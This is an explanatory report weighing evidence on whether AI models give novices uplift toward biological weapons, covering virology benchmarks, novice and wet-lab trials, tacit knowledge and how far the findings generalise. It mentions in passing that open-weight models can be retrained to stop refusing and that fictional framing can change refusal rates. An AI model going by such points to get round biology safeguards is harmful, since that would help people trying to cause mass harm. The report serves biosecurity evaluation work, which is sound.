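Twenty people are too few to support even that claim. The median of zero describes the typical participant, but the risk from a widely available model may come from the unusual person who does well with it. One high score among ten people is consistent with a true rate anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 45 percent, and zero high scores among the ten Beam users are consistent with any rate up to about 31 percent. If one in ten novices could write a strong plan with one model and one in a hundred with another, a trial would need about 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the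 difference.

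## Do high scores on biology questions show that a model can help?

The trials of attack planning were too small to detect a moderate effect. A benchmark, or fixed set of exam questions, avoids this problem because a model can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon and repeat the test the next day. Ho and Berg's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), found that benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's.

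A benchmark supplies the questions, however, so it can't show whether a novice would have known what to ask.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. It has 322 questions about fixing problems in laboratory work with viruses, many with an image. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people involved in the test, 57 virologists helped develop it. They drew many of the questions from obscure problems in their own experiments and tried to make them hard to answer with a web search. SecureBio limited the test to methods with dual-use potential and left out overtly hazardous material. A high score therefore shows general skill with viruses, which would be as useful to a vaccine researcher as to an attacker.

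Ho and Berg consider this test much more informative about risk than the two other benchmarks that companies use most. One, LAB-Bench, covers general research skills. In one part, the model has to find errors inserted into published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. The other, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, seems to them more like a science quiz.

The Virology Capabilities Test is multiple-choice. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the person or model has to pick out all the true ones; one mistake makes the whole answer wrong (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). SecureBio gave about three dozen experts questions from their own specialities that they had not helped to write. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and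 colleagues. Their average score was about 22 percent.

That figure makes the experts look worse than they were. If every question had five statements, someone who tossed a coin for each would get all five right about 3 percent of the time, and someone who judged each statement correctly 74 percent of the time would score 22 percent. The table applies the same calculation to recent models, assuming for simplicity that mistakes on different statements are independent.

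| | Questions fully correct | Statements correct, if every question had five |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 22% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61% | 91% |

The models' scores come from SecureBio's own testing, including its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026). When the test came out, GPT-4o outscored 53 percent of the experts and OpenAI's o3 outscored 95 percent. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 outscored all of them. According to Hindustan Times, the latest models perform about as well as teams of top virologists.

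A score of 61 percent would look mediocre without a human score to compare it with. Under STREAM, a set of standards for reporting such results, developers should therefore include a comparison such as expert performance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro to illustrate how more information about such comparisons would help readers.

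Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. SecureBio left refused questions out of GPT-6.2 Astra's score and tested a version with its biological filters switched off, so the score measures what the model knows rather than what the public product would tell a user. Leaving out refusals can also distort comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4 did very well on another SecureBio test, about work with human pathogens, but it refused more than 90 percent of the questions, and the few it answered may well have been easier than the rest.

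### Novices with models and novices without

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from SecureBio and the American company Scale AI, tested whether people can use the models' knowledge. Their study, published in February 2026, had 57 participants with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten participants, from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions from six benchmarks over two months, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. They usually did one long task each from the remaining two benchmarks, either with or without models.

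Participants had up to an hour and a half to answer a question from the Virology Capabilities Test and up to 13 hours for the longest task, a six-part virus design problem. Those with models could switch between several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Those without models had to avoid even the AI summaries above search results.

According to Zhang and colleagues, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But they label the interval an odds ratio, and their adjusted accuracy figures rise from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times. Readers could also confuse odds with likelihood in the UK AI Security Institute's result on written protocols. If 5 percent of the internet group's answers were right, the interval implies that between 12 and 27 percent would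 be right with a model, and even 12 percent would be a big improvement.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored an average of 5.1 percent with the internet and 27.7 percent with models. If every question had five statements, the novices with only the internet judged about 55 percent of the statements correctly, barely better than chance, and those with models judged about 77 percent correctly. On the human-pathogen test, the score rose from 10.4 percent with the internet to 41.3 percent with models.

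Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the eight benchmarks, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. On the fourth, which covered basic laboratory techniques in molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5 percent and the novices 25.3 percent. But the experts had at most half an hour per question and no language model, while the novices had three times as long and several models. An expert with the same models and time might well have beaten both groups. Extra time doesn't explain the gap between novices with models and novices with only the internet, because both had the same time limits and the internet-only scores hardly rose as people kept working.

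All the answers to the written questions came from ten people, who can't represent novices in general no matter how many questions they answer, especially since some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts. The alternating design has the advantage of comparing each person with themselves, but what someone learned from a model could have helped them later when they worked without one.

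Access to models made no significant difference on the 13-hour task. The internet-only group averaged 58.2 percent and the group with models averaged 53.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, so the task tested how well people could interpret the paper rather than whether they could find it. If so, the result fits Soice and colleagues' argument that models help mainly by leading people to the right protocol. The support is weak because only about 15 people did the task and its instructions accidentally left out a required section.

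Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and they conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The figure can't support such a strong conclusion, because it comes from what participants happened to write about their tasks, and because the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out the overtly hazardous material that a model would be most likely to refuse. When the researchers gave the virus design task directly to four models, two refused most or all of it.

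### Why the models did better on their own

Novices who used models often scored lower than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2 percent alone, and novices using them scored 25.3 percent. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 60.5 and 42.2 percent. The novices would probably have scored higher if they had pasted in each question and copied the model's answer.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of model. Researchers can pick out the best model for a subject after the test, but a novice has to choose without knowing which one that is. On the human-pathogen test, the novices scored 41.3 percent, almost exactly the average model's score.

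The rest probably comes from the novices' own judgement. About 83 percent of the participants with models tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure how to interpret differences between models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking helps only if the person can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and a novice replaces 40 of its answers, choosing which ones no better than at random. About 20 of those 40 answers were right. If 5 percent of the novice's replacements are right, the novice gains two correct answers and loses about 20, so the score falls from 50 to about 32. An expert who mostly replaced wrong answers would raise the score.

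The participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. When participants with models said they were 100 percent sure, they were right about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for those without models. A confident mistake that loses one mark in an exam could ruin weeks of laboratory work before anyone notices.

The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test that covers many subjects, on which novices with models scored 27.8 percent and the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model helps with more open-ended problems. But the study used only 18 questions from this exam, and a few participants found exam questions posted online in full, so the novices' advantage may have had little to do with the models.

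The gap between novices and models means that a model's own score doesn't measure uplift. The gap could shrink as people learn when to trust a model, and uplift would then grow even if the models stopped improving. So far, participants have failed to make use of many of the models' correct answers, even in a task where they only had to select the right statements.

### Reasons a high score can mislead

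The choice of questions affects the measured uplift. Because the virologists tried to write questions that a web search wouldn't answer, the internet-only group was bound to do badly. A project might raise 100 practical questions, 90 of which a patient person could answer by searching. A benchmark made from the other ten would show a very large advantage for a model, though most of the project would go much the same without one. But the project might fail without answers to those ten.

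Multiple-choice questions also list the possible explanations, which a scientist in the lab would have to think of. SecureBio's World Class Biology test instead has 96 questions that require written answers. GPT-5.5 scored 53 percent on it, so models don't depend entirely on seeing the options. But written answers are harder to mark, and the reliability of automated graders is still uncertain.

Some models may have seen the questions in training, which is mainly a concern for benchmarks with published questions, such as LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam. A model can also pick up on accidental clues, for instance if the true statements tend to be longer than the false ones. SecureBio wrote a second version of the Virology Capabilities Test that is more resistant to such shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on both. If the model had relied heavily on clues that the new version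 removed, its score should have fallen, unless the new questions were also easier.

A benchmark stops being useful when nearly every new model does well on it. A SecureBio researcher says in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that many biology tests are "pretty much saturated". In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates from the pattern of answers how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, but some difficult ones still separate the models, and recent gains are concentrated in those tasks.

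An overall score can make a large gain on difficult questions look small. If every model gets the same 80 of 100 questions right, a rise from 88 to 94 overall is a rise from 8 to 14 on the other 20, or from 40 to 70 percent. Ellison and colleagues describe the difficult tasks as "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks", and a better score on them doesn't confirm that relevance.

### Scores as an early warning

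Ho and Berg argue that benchmark results are more informative when they are low. A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to help anyone much, while a model that answers them well may or may not be able to help. They note that question-and-answer tests generally miss hands-on tacit knowledge and the difficulty of getting into a well-equipped laboratory. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares high scores to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't show that someone can drive. The comparison fits the Virology Capabilities Test a little less well, because its questions come from problems that working virologists faced.

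AI Frontiers argues for acting on the scores anyway. Good safeguards can take months to build, since developers have to decide what a model should refuse, collect examples and train filters. If they wait for proof of harm, the model will already be in public use. This is a good argument for preparing early, even if high scores often turn out to be false alarms.

The commentary goes further, claiming that public models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude" because they could give hundreds of millions of people skills that only a few hundred top virologists had. This assumes that users acquire the skill that a model's score measures. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices acquired only part of that skill in written tasks, and a later trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory found no significant benefit from models.

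AI Frontiers also complains that companies set their thresholds for concern so high that a real virologist, who could do serious harm, might score too low to cause alarm. The complaint is reasonable, but it also shows how little the score measures. The experts who averaged 22 percent can grow viruses and run experiments, but the test gave them no credit for this. A model that scores 61 percent would need a person to do that work.

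Ho and Berg conclude that the tests they reviewed make it plausible that models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but are not strong evidence of it. They therefore think Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when the company said it could no longer rule out the risk. A precaution needs less proof than a claim that models have already made attacks easier.

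The scores are now less useful for deciding which models to put through a slow and expensive trial with people. When some models scored below the experts and others above, a benchmark could help a company choose. Leading models now routinely score far above the experts, so passing that mark no longer identifies the models that most need a trial.

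## Does the help work at the laboratory bench?

Models now outscore virologists on written questions about laboratory work, and novices who use them outscore novices who have only the internet. To test whether models also help with physical work, Active Site, a research non-profit, gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, some with models and some with only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found no significant benefit from the models. Of the novices with models, 5.2 percent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet.

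### Eight weeks without a teacher

Active Site accepted only people who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could choose any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. The models ran without the companies' separate safety filters, so those filters can't explain the result. The models could still have refused questions because of their training. The organisers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group and stopped everyone from emailing or messaging other people for help.

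The five tasks used harmless materials and were modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Three formed the core series of steps: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring tiny amounts of liquid and an exercise in measuring genetic material. Staff told participants what result to aim for, but not how to get it. Participants had to find a protocol, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

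The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Active Site had registered its main measure before the trial began, so it couldn't switch to a more convenient one afterwards. These precautions mattered especially because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member companies had an interest in the result, helped fund the trial. Staff lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial, but before they knew who had used a model. They lowered it because participants had received too little material to reach the original mark.

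### Four successes against five

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with a model and five without. If models made no difference, the group with models would do at least this well about 76 percent of the time, so the result gives no sign of a benefit. But Active Site notes in its summary that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Two more successes would have put the group with models ahead.

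The group with models did better on four of the five separate tasks. The largest difference was in keeping cells alive, where 69 percent succeeded with a model and 55 percent without. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), but became significant (p = 0.025) when Hong and colleagues left out people who had missed too many sessions.

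Both p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Hong and colleagues tested only for improvement, and the more common test for a difference in either direction would have given larger p-values. They also did not correct for testing several tasks, because they reasoned that each measured a separate skill. Neither result would be significant with the correction that OpenAI used in its planning trial. The faster progress makes it more plausible that the models helped with this task, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

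On the virus task, 18 percent of people with a model succeeded, compared with 12 percent of those without. Part of this gap came from the earlier task, because people could attempt to produce the virus only after they had succeeded with the cells. Among those who succeeded with the cells, 26 percent with a model and 21 percent without produced the virus.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, and found that more people with models than without them completed 21 of the 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. A few extra people who persist can therefore put their group ahead at every step. Still, the pattern suggests that models helped people get started and get further, which could matter to someone with more than eight weeks.

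Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They assumed that models have related effects on different tasks, so the tasks that many people passed help to estimate the effect on those that few passed. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task of this kind is about 1.4 times as high with a model as without one, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance that models help at all at about 85 percent.

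For the core sequence, the combined estimate is 1.32, even though the group with models completed it slightly less often. The estimate is above 1 because it also uses results from the other tasks. Hong and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered. A single ratio also can't apply to every task. On the warm-up, 78 percent of the internet group succeeded, so even if everyone with models had succeeded, their rate would have been only 1.3 times as high.

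### Why 153 people were too few

Active Site chose the size of the trial based on pilot work, which suggested that far more people would succeed than did. The table compares the success rates it assumed with the actual ones.

| Task | Internet only, assumed | Internet only, actual | With a model, assumed | With a model, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping cells alive | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
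| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The planning assumptions were roughly right for the cell task and far too high for the other two. Hong and colleagues write that people did much better on the cell task than anyone had anticipated, but the planning figure for the internet group was only two points too low.

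If the assumed rates had been right, about 14 people in the internet group and 31 in the other would have completed the sequence, and the trial would rarely have missed a difference that large. The actual rate was 6.6 percent, so doubling the odds of finishing would raise it only to about 12 percent. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. By a rough estimate, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance.

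The trial rules out a large benefit in percentage points but not as a ratio. Active Site had expected models to make people 2.15 times as likely to finish, a gain of 21.6 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for the actual ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes 2.15. In percentage points, the interval runs from about 10 points worse to 7 points better, which excludes the expected gain. It also excludes the ten-point rise that Righetti assumed in his risk model, at least for eight weeks of work with models from mid-2025.

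The result surprised people outside Active Site too. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey taken before the results were known. It covered 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). Hong and colleagues report the survey's forecasts as 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the group with models. The forecasters were too optimistic about both the novices and the models. Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, writes in a 2026 post for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat after seeing the result.

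### Ten people at Los Alamos

A smaller study published two months earlier, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, seemed more favourable to models. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. All ten attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria, and anyone who failed could try once more.

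On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished all the steps, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with the model and three without it had finished. Finishing didn't guarantee the right product, which a laboratory test found in samples from only three people with the model and two without it.

Those final numbers are almost no evidence of whether the model helped. When two equal groups share five successes, one must have at least three, and by luck alone it will be the group with the model half the time. Experts also gave brief guidance to people who were stuck. This helped show where novices had trouble, but it gave even the internet group help that a lone attacker would lack.

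The researchers' observations may be more useful than their counts. In early sessions, they used a version of ChatGPT with voice and camera features, which repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Volunteers also found these features distracting and mostly went back to reading text. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve the problem with the equipment, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

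The Los Alamos researchers conclude that such studies should focus on how models help or mislead people, because individuals vary too much for small trials to give a clear statistical answer. Active Site's trial shows that even 153 people may not be enough. But a detailed account of ten people can't show how often models help, so it can't replace a large trial with a comparison group. A large trial that keeps good records can show both how often models help and how they help or mislead people.

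### Unskilled hands or wrong advice?

Records from Active Site's trial show that much of the models' advice was bad, so the result can't be explained simply by novices failing to carry out good advice. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

Assembling DNA was the only task on which the group with models did slightly worse than the internet group. Before any work at the bench, participants had to choose the right parts from a supplied stock and a suitable method for joining them. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, even though this planning can all be done on a computer and so ought to suit a language model. People with models did submit their first requests sooner.

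By the trial's original count, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, so the other 44 appeared to have known what to do but failed at the bench.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, that changes this conclusion. They explain that many of the 56 had requested several parts, only some of which were right, so the researchers checked the participants' laboratory notebooks to see which parts each person had used in their last attempt.

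| Stage | People with models |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right parts | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and didn't succeed, 31 had used the wrong parts or the wrong method in their last attempt, which would have failed however skilled they were. Only the other 17 had a plan that could have worked. Poor technique may therefore explain far fewer of the failures than the original count suggested.

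However, the counts don't show that a model caused all 31 failures. A participant might have ignored good advice or left out information that the model needed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models often gave wrong advice and handled poor prompts badly, so both the models and their users probably contributed. The cause matters less to a novice than to a developer, because the experiment fails either way.

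The table also has no figures for the internet group, in which 14 of 76 people succeeded at the same task. People in that group had to make the same choices without a model, and many presumably chose wrongly too. Without matching counts, readers can't tell whether the models caused more wrong choices than a web search would have, or simply failed to prevent them.

Rodriguez and colleagues divide the 12 successes by the 29 people with a workable plan and conclude that the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41 percent. Dividing by the original 56 people gives 21 percent. The researchers acknowledge that people who used the wrong parts might have failed at the bench even with the right ones.

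There is good reason to expect this, because the 29 people selected themselves by making the right choices. They may have been more careful or quicker to learn than the rest, and the same qualities would help at the bench. Other results from the trial support this. People who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to keep their cells alive. Nine people in the whole trial succeeded at both assembling DNA and producing the virus, compared with about four expected if success at one were unrelated to success at the other.

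If the 31 people who used the wrong parts and method had received the right ones and then succeeded as often as the 29, the whole group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. If they had succeeded half as often, it would have had about 18. The 41 percent rate is therefore best read as an upper estimate for the average novice. Even in the self-selected group, which had a workable plan, more than half failed.

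The reanalysis isn't fully independent of the trial. Two of its four authors, Nelly Mak and Jon Sanders, appear in the acknowledgements of the original paper, Mak for comments on the manuscript and Sanders for help with the study. They still questioned one of the trial's main interpretations, and they based the new counts on notebooks that the participants wrote during the trial.

### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

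People who doubt that models could help a novice make a biological weapon often point to tacit knowledge. Instructions have been published for decades, so if they were enough, models would mostly save time. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that the gap between having instructions and being able to carry them out is enormous. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under supervision.

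Moving small amounts of liquid is a basic laboratory skill, but according to Olvera, students sometimes need more than 50 attempts before they can do it correctly. The right technique depends on the liquid and on conditions in the room, and experienced people adjust to these by feel. Biological materials are also fragile, so a small handling mistake can ruin an experiment without any visible sign. A model trained on every published protocol would still lack the knowledge that scientists never wrote down.

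SecureBio researchers Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak take the opposite view in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole protocol and recognise common failures in weeks to months. Learning to work out the cause of an unfamiliar failure, they estimate, takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to causing harm doesn't require it.

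They also point out that many people have basic laboratory skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students, some of them still at school, enter an international competition in engineering biological systems each year. Amateurs work in community laboratories and sometimes at home. Many protocols also work even if a beginner makes a fair number of mistakes.

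These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but as Olvera points out, most of the students had teachers. An attacker working in secret would have trouble finding one. Active Site's trial is more informative here because its participants had no teachers. Its results support Jia and colleagues on the basic skills. About four in five people passed the warm-up in measuring liquids, typically after five attempts with a model and eight without. More than half of the internet group kept their cells alive, which many people had expected to depend heavily on learning from a mentor.

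The results of the later tasks support Olvera more. Only 12 percent of the internet group and 18 percent of the group with models produced the harmless virus, although Active Site gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and most of what they needed. Participants also did the tasks separately, whereas an attacker would have to combine them into a single project.

So the two sides disagree less about how people learn than about which skills an attacker needs. A few months of practice might remove much of the barrier if basic techniques are enough, but it might take years if the attacker has to diagnose unfamiliar failures. Jia and colleagues' claim about the simplest route is therefore central to their argument, but nobody could test it fully without trying to make something dangerous.

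Whether a model can help also depends on what kind of tacit knowledge is missing. Jia and colleagues distinguish between knowledge that experts could write down but usually don't, physical skill, and know-how that a team shares. A model could plausibly supply much of the first kind. Physical skill is harder to teach in text, and both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

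Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less convinced that the models had helped them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so the drop in the first group's opinion probably reflects disappointment with the models rather than with the work in general.

### Would newer models do better?

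Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in the transcripts, and that these models give better answers to poor prompts. They therefore expect that a new trial might find more uplift. The prediction is reasonable, particularly for assembling DNA, because 31 people failed at that task with plans that a better model might have corrected.

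If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right parts and method, and 41 percent of them had succeeded, the success rate for the whole group of 77 would have been about 32 percent, compared with 18 percent for the internet group. This rough estimate of a 14-point gain is close to a best case for correcting this one mistake, because it assumes that everyone follows the better advice and that the less successful participants are as skilled at the bench as the others. A better model might also help with other steps, which this calculation leaves out.

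No published trial with novices at the bench appears to have confirmed a benefit from the 2026 models. The available trials used models from 2025 or earlier.

Novices might also get more out of the same models with practice. Everyone in Active Site's trial had four hours of training in using them, but 40 percent of the people with models never uploaded an image, even though images might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Righetti suggests that trials may therefore underestimate what people could eventually do. The evidence for this is thin, because people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, weren't significantly more likely to keep their cells alive.

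Righetti wants researchers to run large trials of this kind about every six months. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. The trial cost 1.9 million dollars, which he thinks companies or governments could afford, and four people worked on it for more than a year. He sees a shortage of people who can organise such trials as a bigger obstacle than money.

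## How far do the findings generalise?

Repeating laboratory trials every six months would keep the evidence closer to the models people use. Even a recent result might not hold outside its own study, though, because the main studies differ in what the models would refuse, who used them and how long those people had.

| Study | Models | Safeguards | Users | Task and time | Run or funded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
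| Soice and colleagues | Mid-2023 | Mostly on | Students with no life-science background | Questions to chatbots, 1 hour | MIT |
| Mouton and colleagues | Summer 2023 | On | Mixed teams of three | Attack plan, 7 weeks | RAND, with Gryphon Scientific |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 trial | GPT-4 | Off for biologists, on for students | 50 biologists, 50 students | Five written tasks, up to 5 hours | OpenAI, with Gryphon Scientific |
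| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | On | 57 novices | Written and design tasks, up to 13 hours each | Mostly SecureBio and Scale AI |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Separate filters off, trained refusals possible | 153 novices | Harmless laboratory tasks, 8 weeks | Active Site, part-funded by an industry body |
| *Beam* report | 2026 | Not stated | 20 novices | Written plan, 5 hours | Reflection, Beam's developer |

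### Older models and changing safeguards

RAND's exercise tested models from the summer of 2023 and was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Active Site tested models from mid-2025. Later models know more biology and make fewer mistakes, so both results probably understate how much a model can help now. Publication also takes time. Active Site's results came out in February 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed the transcripts to explain why the models had given bad advice, but by the time they published that November, those models were more than a year old.

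The internet-only baseline also becomes outdated. Zhang and colleagues had to keep their internet-only participants away from the AI summaries above search results, and Active Site blocked AI tools for its internet-only group. Few people outside a trial still use the internet without AI, so uplift over this baseline overstates what a new model adds for someone who already uses an older one.

A study run with safeguards on understates what a user could get by defeating them, while one run with safeguards off overstates what the ordinary product offers. Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut the biology blocks on that model by about 85 percent in August 2026. The company wanted to block fewer harmless requests, and it still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

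If a filter had been stopping 1,000 conversations a day, a cut of that size would leave about 150. The other 850 might all have been harmless, in which case the change made the model more useful without making it more dangerous. But a refusal rate measured in July would no longer describe the product in September, and without testing the same requests both with and without a fictional frame, nobody could tell how much the frame would alter the rate in either month.

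### When anyone can download the model

Findings that depend on refusals don't carry over to open-weight models. Someone who has the model's files can retrain it to stop refusing. The developer can't add a filter to that copy, see what the user asks or close the user's account. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that developers can't recall open-weight models after release and that these models' safeguards are easier to remove.

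RAND's result with LLM A may understate the help people could get from an open-weight model with the same knowledge, because LLM A often refused. The most relevant test of an open-weight model is one with its refusals already removed. Beam refuses more often than Kimi K3, which may matter to a casual user, but the difference is a poor guide to what a determined person could get from either model.

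Open weights let other scientists run the same model years later to check a published result, which they can't do with the two models RAND left unnamed or with a commercial model that its developer has withdrawn.

### Novices, biologists and real attackers

No published laboratory trial appears to have measured uplift among experienced biologists. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested people with doctorates, but only on written work. The laboratory results come from novices, and it isn't obvious whether experienced biologists would gain more or less from a model than novices do. Most of the novices who tried and failed to assemble DNA in Active Site's trial had used the wrong parts or the wrong method, and an experienced biologist would have had a better chance of catching the mistake. But a biologist might also need the model less.

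A trial with biologists would need a harmless task that they often fail, since nobody can measure an improvement in people who nearly always succeed. Such a task would probably take longer than the ones Active Site set, and the participants' time would cost more.

Conditions in the trials also made success more likely than it would be in a real attack. Volunteers worked openly in an equipped laboratory, with materials that couldn't cause an outbreak, and their questions about harmless procedures were unlikely to trigger refusals from the models. An attacker would, however, have the advantage of choosing an agent and a method that suited his skills, whereas everyone in Active Site's trial had the same five tasks. Different agents also require different skills, so a result for one procedure may not apply to another.

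Active Site's trial was long at eight weeks, but a serious project could last much longer. Righetti surveyed biosecurity experts and superforecasters to estimate how long people who intended to make a biological weapon would keep trying. The median estimates were that roughly 35 percent would continue for at least three months, 15 percent for six months and 5 percent for a year. A small set of past plots, including bomb plots, suggested that more would persist, with 46 to 58 percent still going after three months. In both cases, many would-be attackers would give up fairly soon, but those who carried on would have far more attempts than Active Site's volunteers.

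More time would raise the success rate with or without a model, so it wouldn't necessarily raise the uplift. A five-hour test can exaggerate the uplift for a long project, because the internet-only group might have found the same facts within a week. An eight-week trial could miss benefits that come later, such as when a model solves a problem in the fifth month and keeps someone from giving up.

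### From chatbots to AI agents

In the studies in the table, people mostly asked a chatbot questions and did the rest themselves. An AI agent can carry out a series of steps on a computer, such as finding data, writing code and running other programs. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that agents can now operate specialised biological AI tools, which learn from data such as genomes and protein structures. This could open the tools to less experienced people and let experts try many more designs.

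Tests of chat answers miss such help, so they probably understate what current systems can do, though it's much less clear by how much. Righetti and colleagues think a shortage of good biological data may still limit the specialised tools, and someone would have to make and test whatever the tools designed. Developers seldom check the tools themselves for misuse. More than 100 researchers have endorsed safety testing before release, but developers have done it for fewer than 2.5 percent of releases.

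Some writers also consider whether an AI agent could decide by itself to build a weapon. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started such a project, obtained biological materials, run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent or released one. The more immediate concern in the article is that AI agents could make the work easier for a person who already means harm.

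### Withheld details and interested authors

Researchers have good reasons to withhold prompts, answers and marking schemes, but outsiders then can't repeat the work, which makes both false alarms and false reassurances harder to correct. RAND altered its prompts, Esvelt withheld his most worrying chats, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 in 2024 without saying how many people took part or whether the result was statistically significant. Active Site could describe its tasks more openly because they were harmless, whereas tests that more closely resemble an attack can't safely be published in as much detail.

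The people who run these studies often have a stake in the answer. A developer would like to find that its model is safe to release, although a warning can also advertise how capable the model is. Biosecurity organisations would attract less attention and money if the risk were small. Sceptics can have interests too. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argued that the evidence for concern was weak, and several of them worked at Cohere or Mistral, which develop language models.

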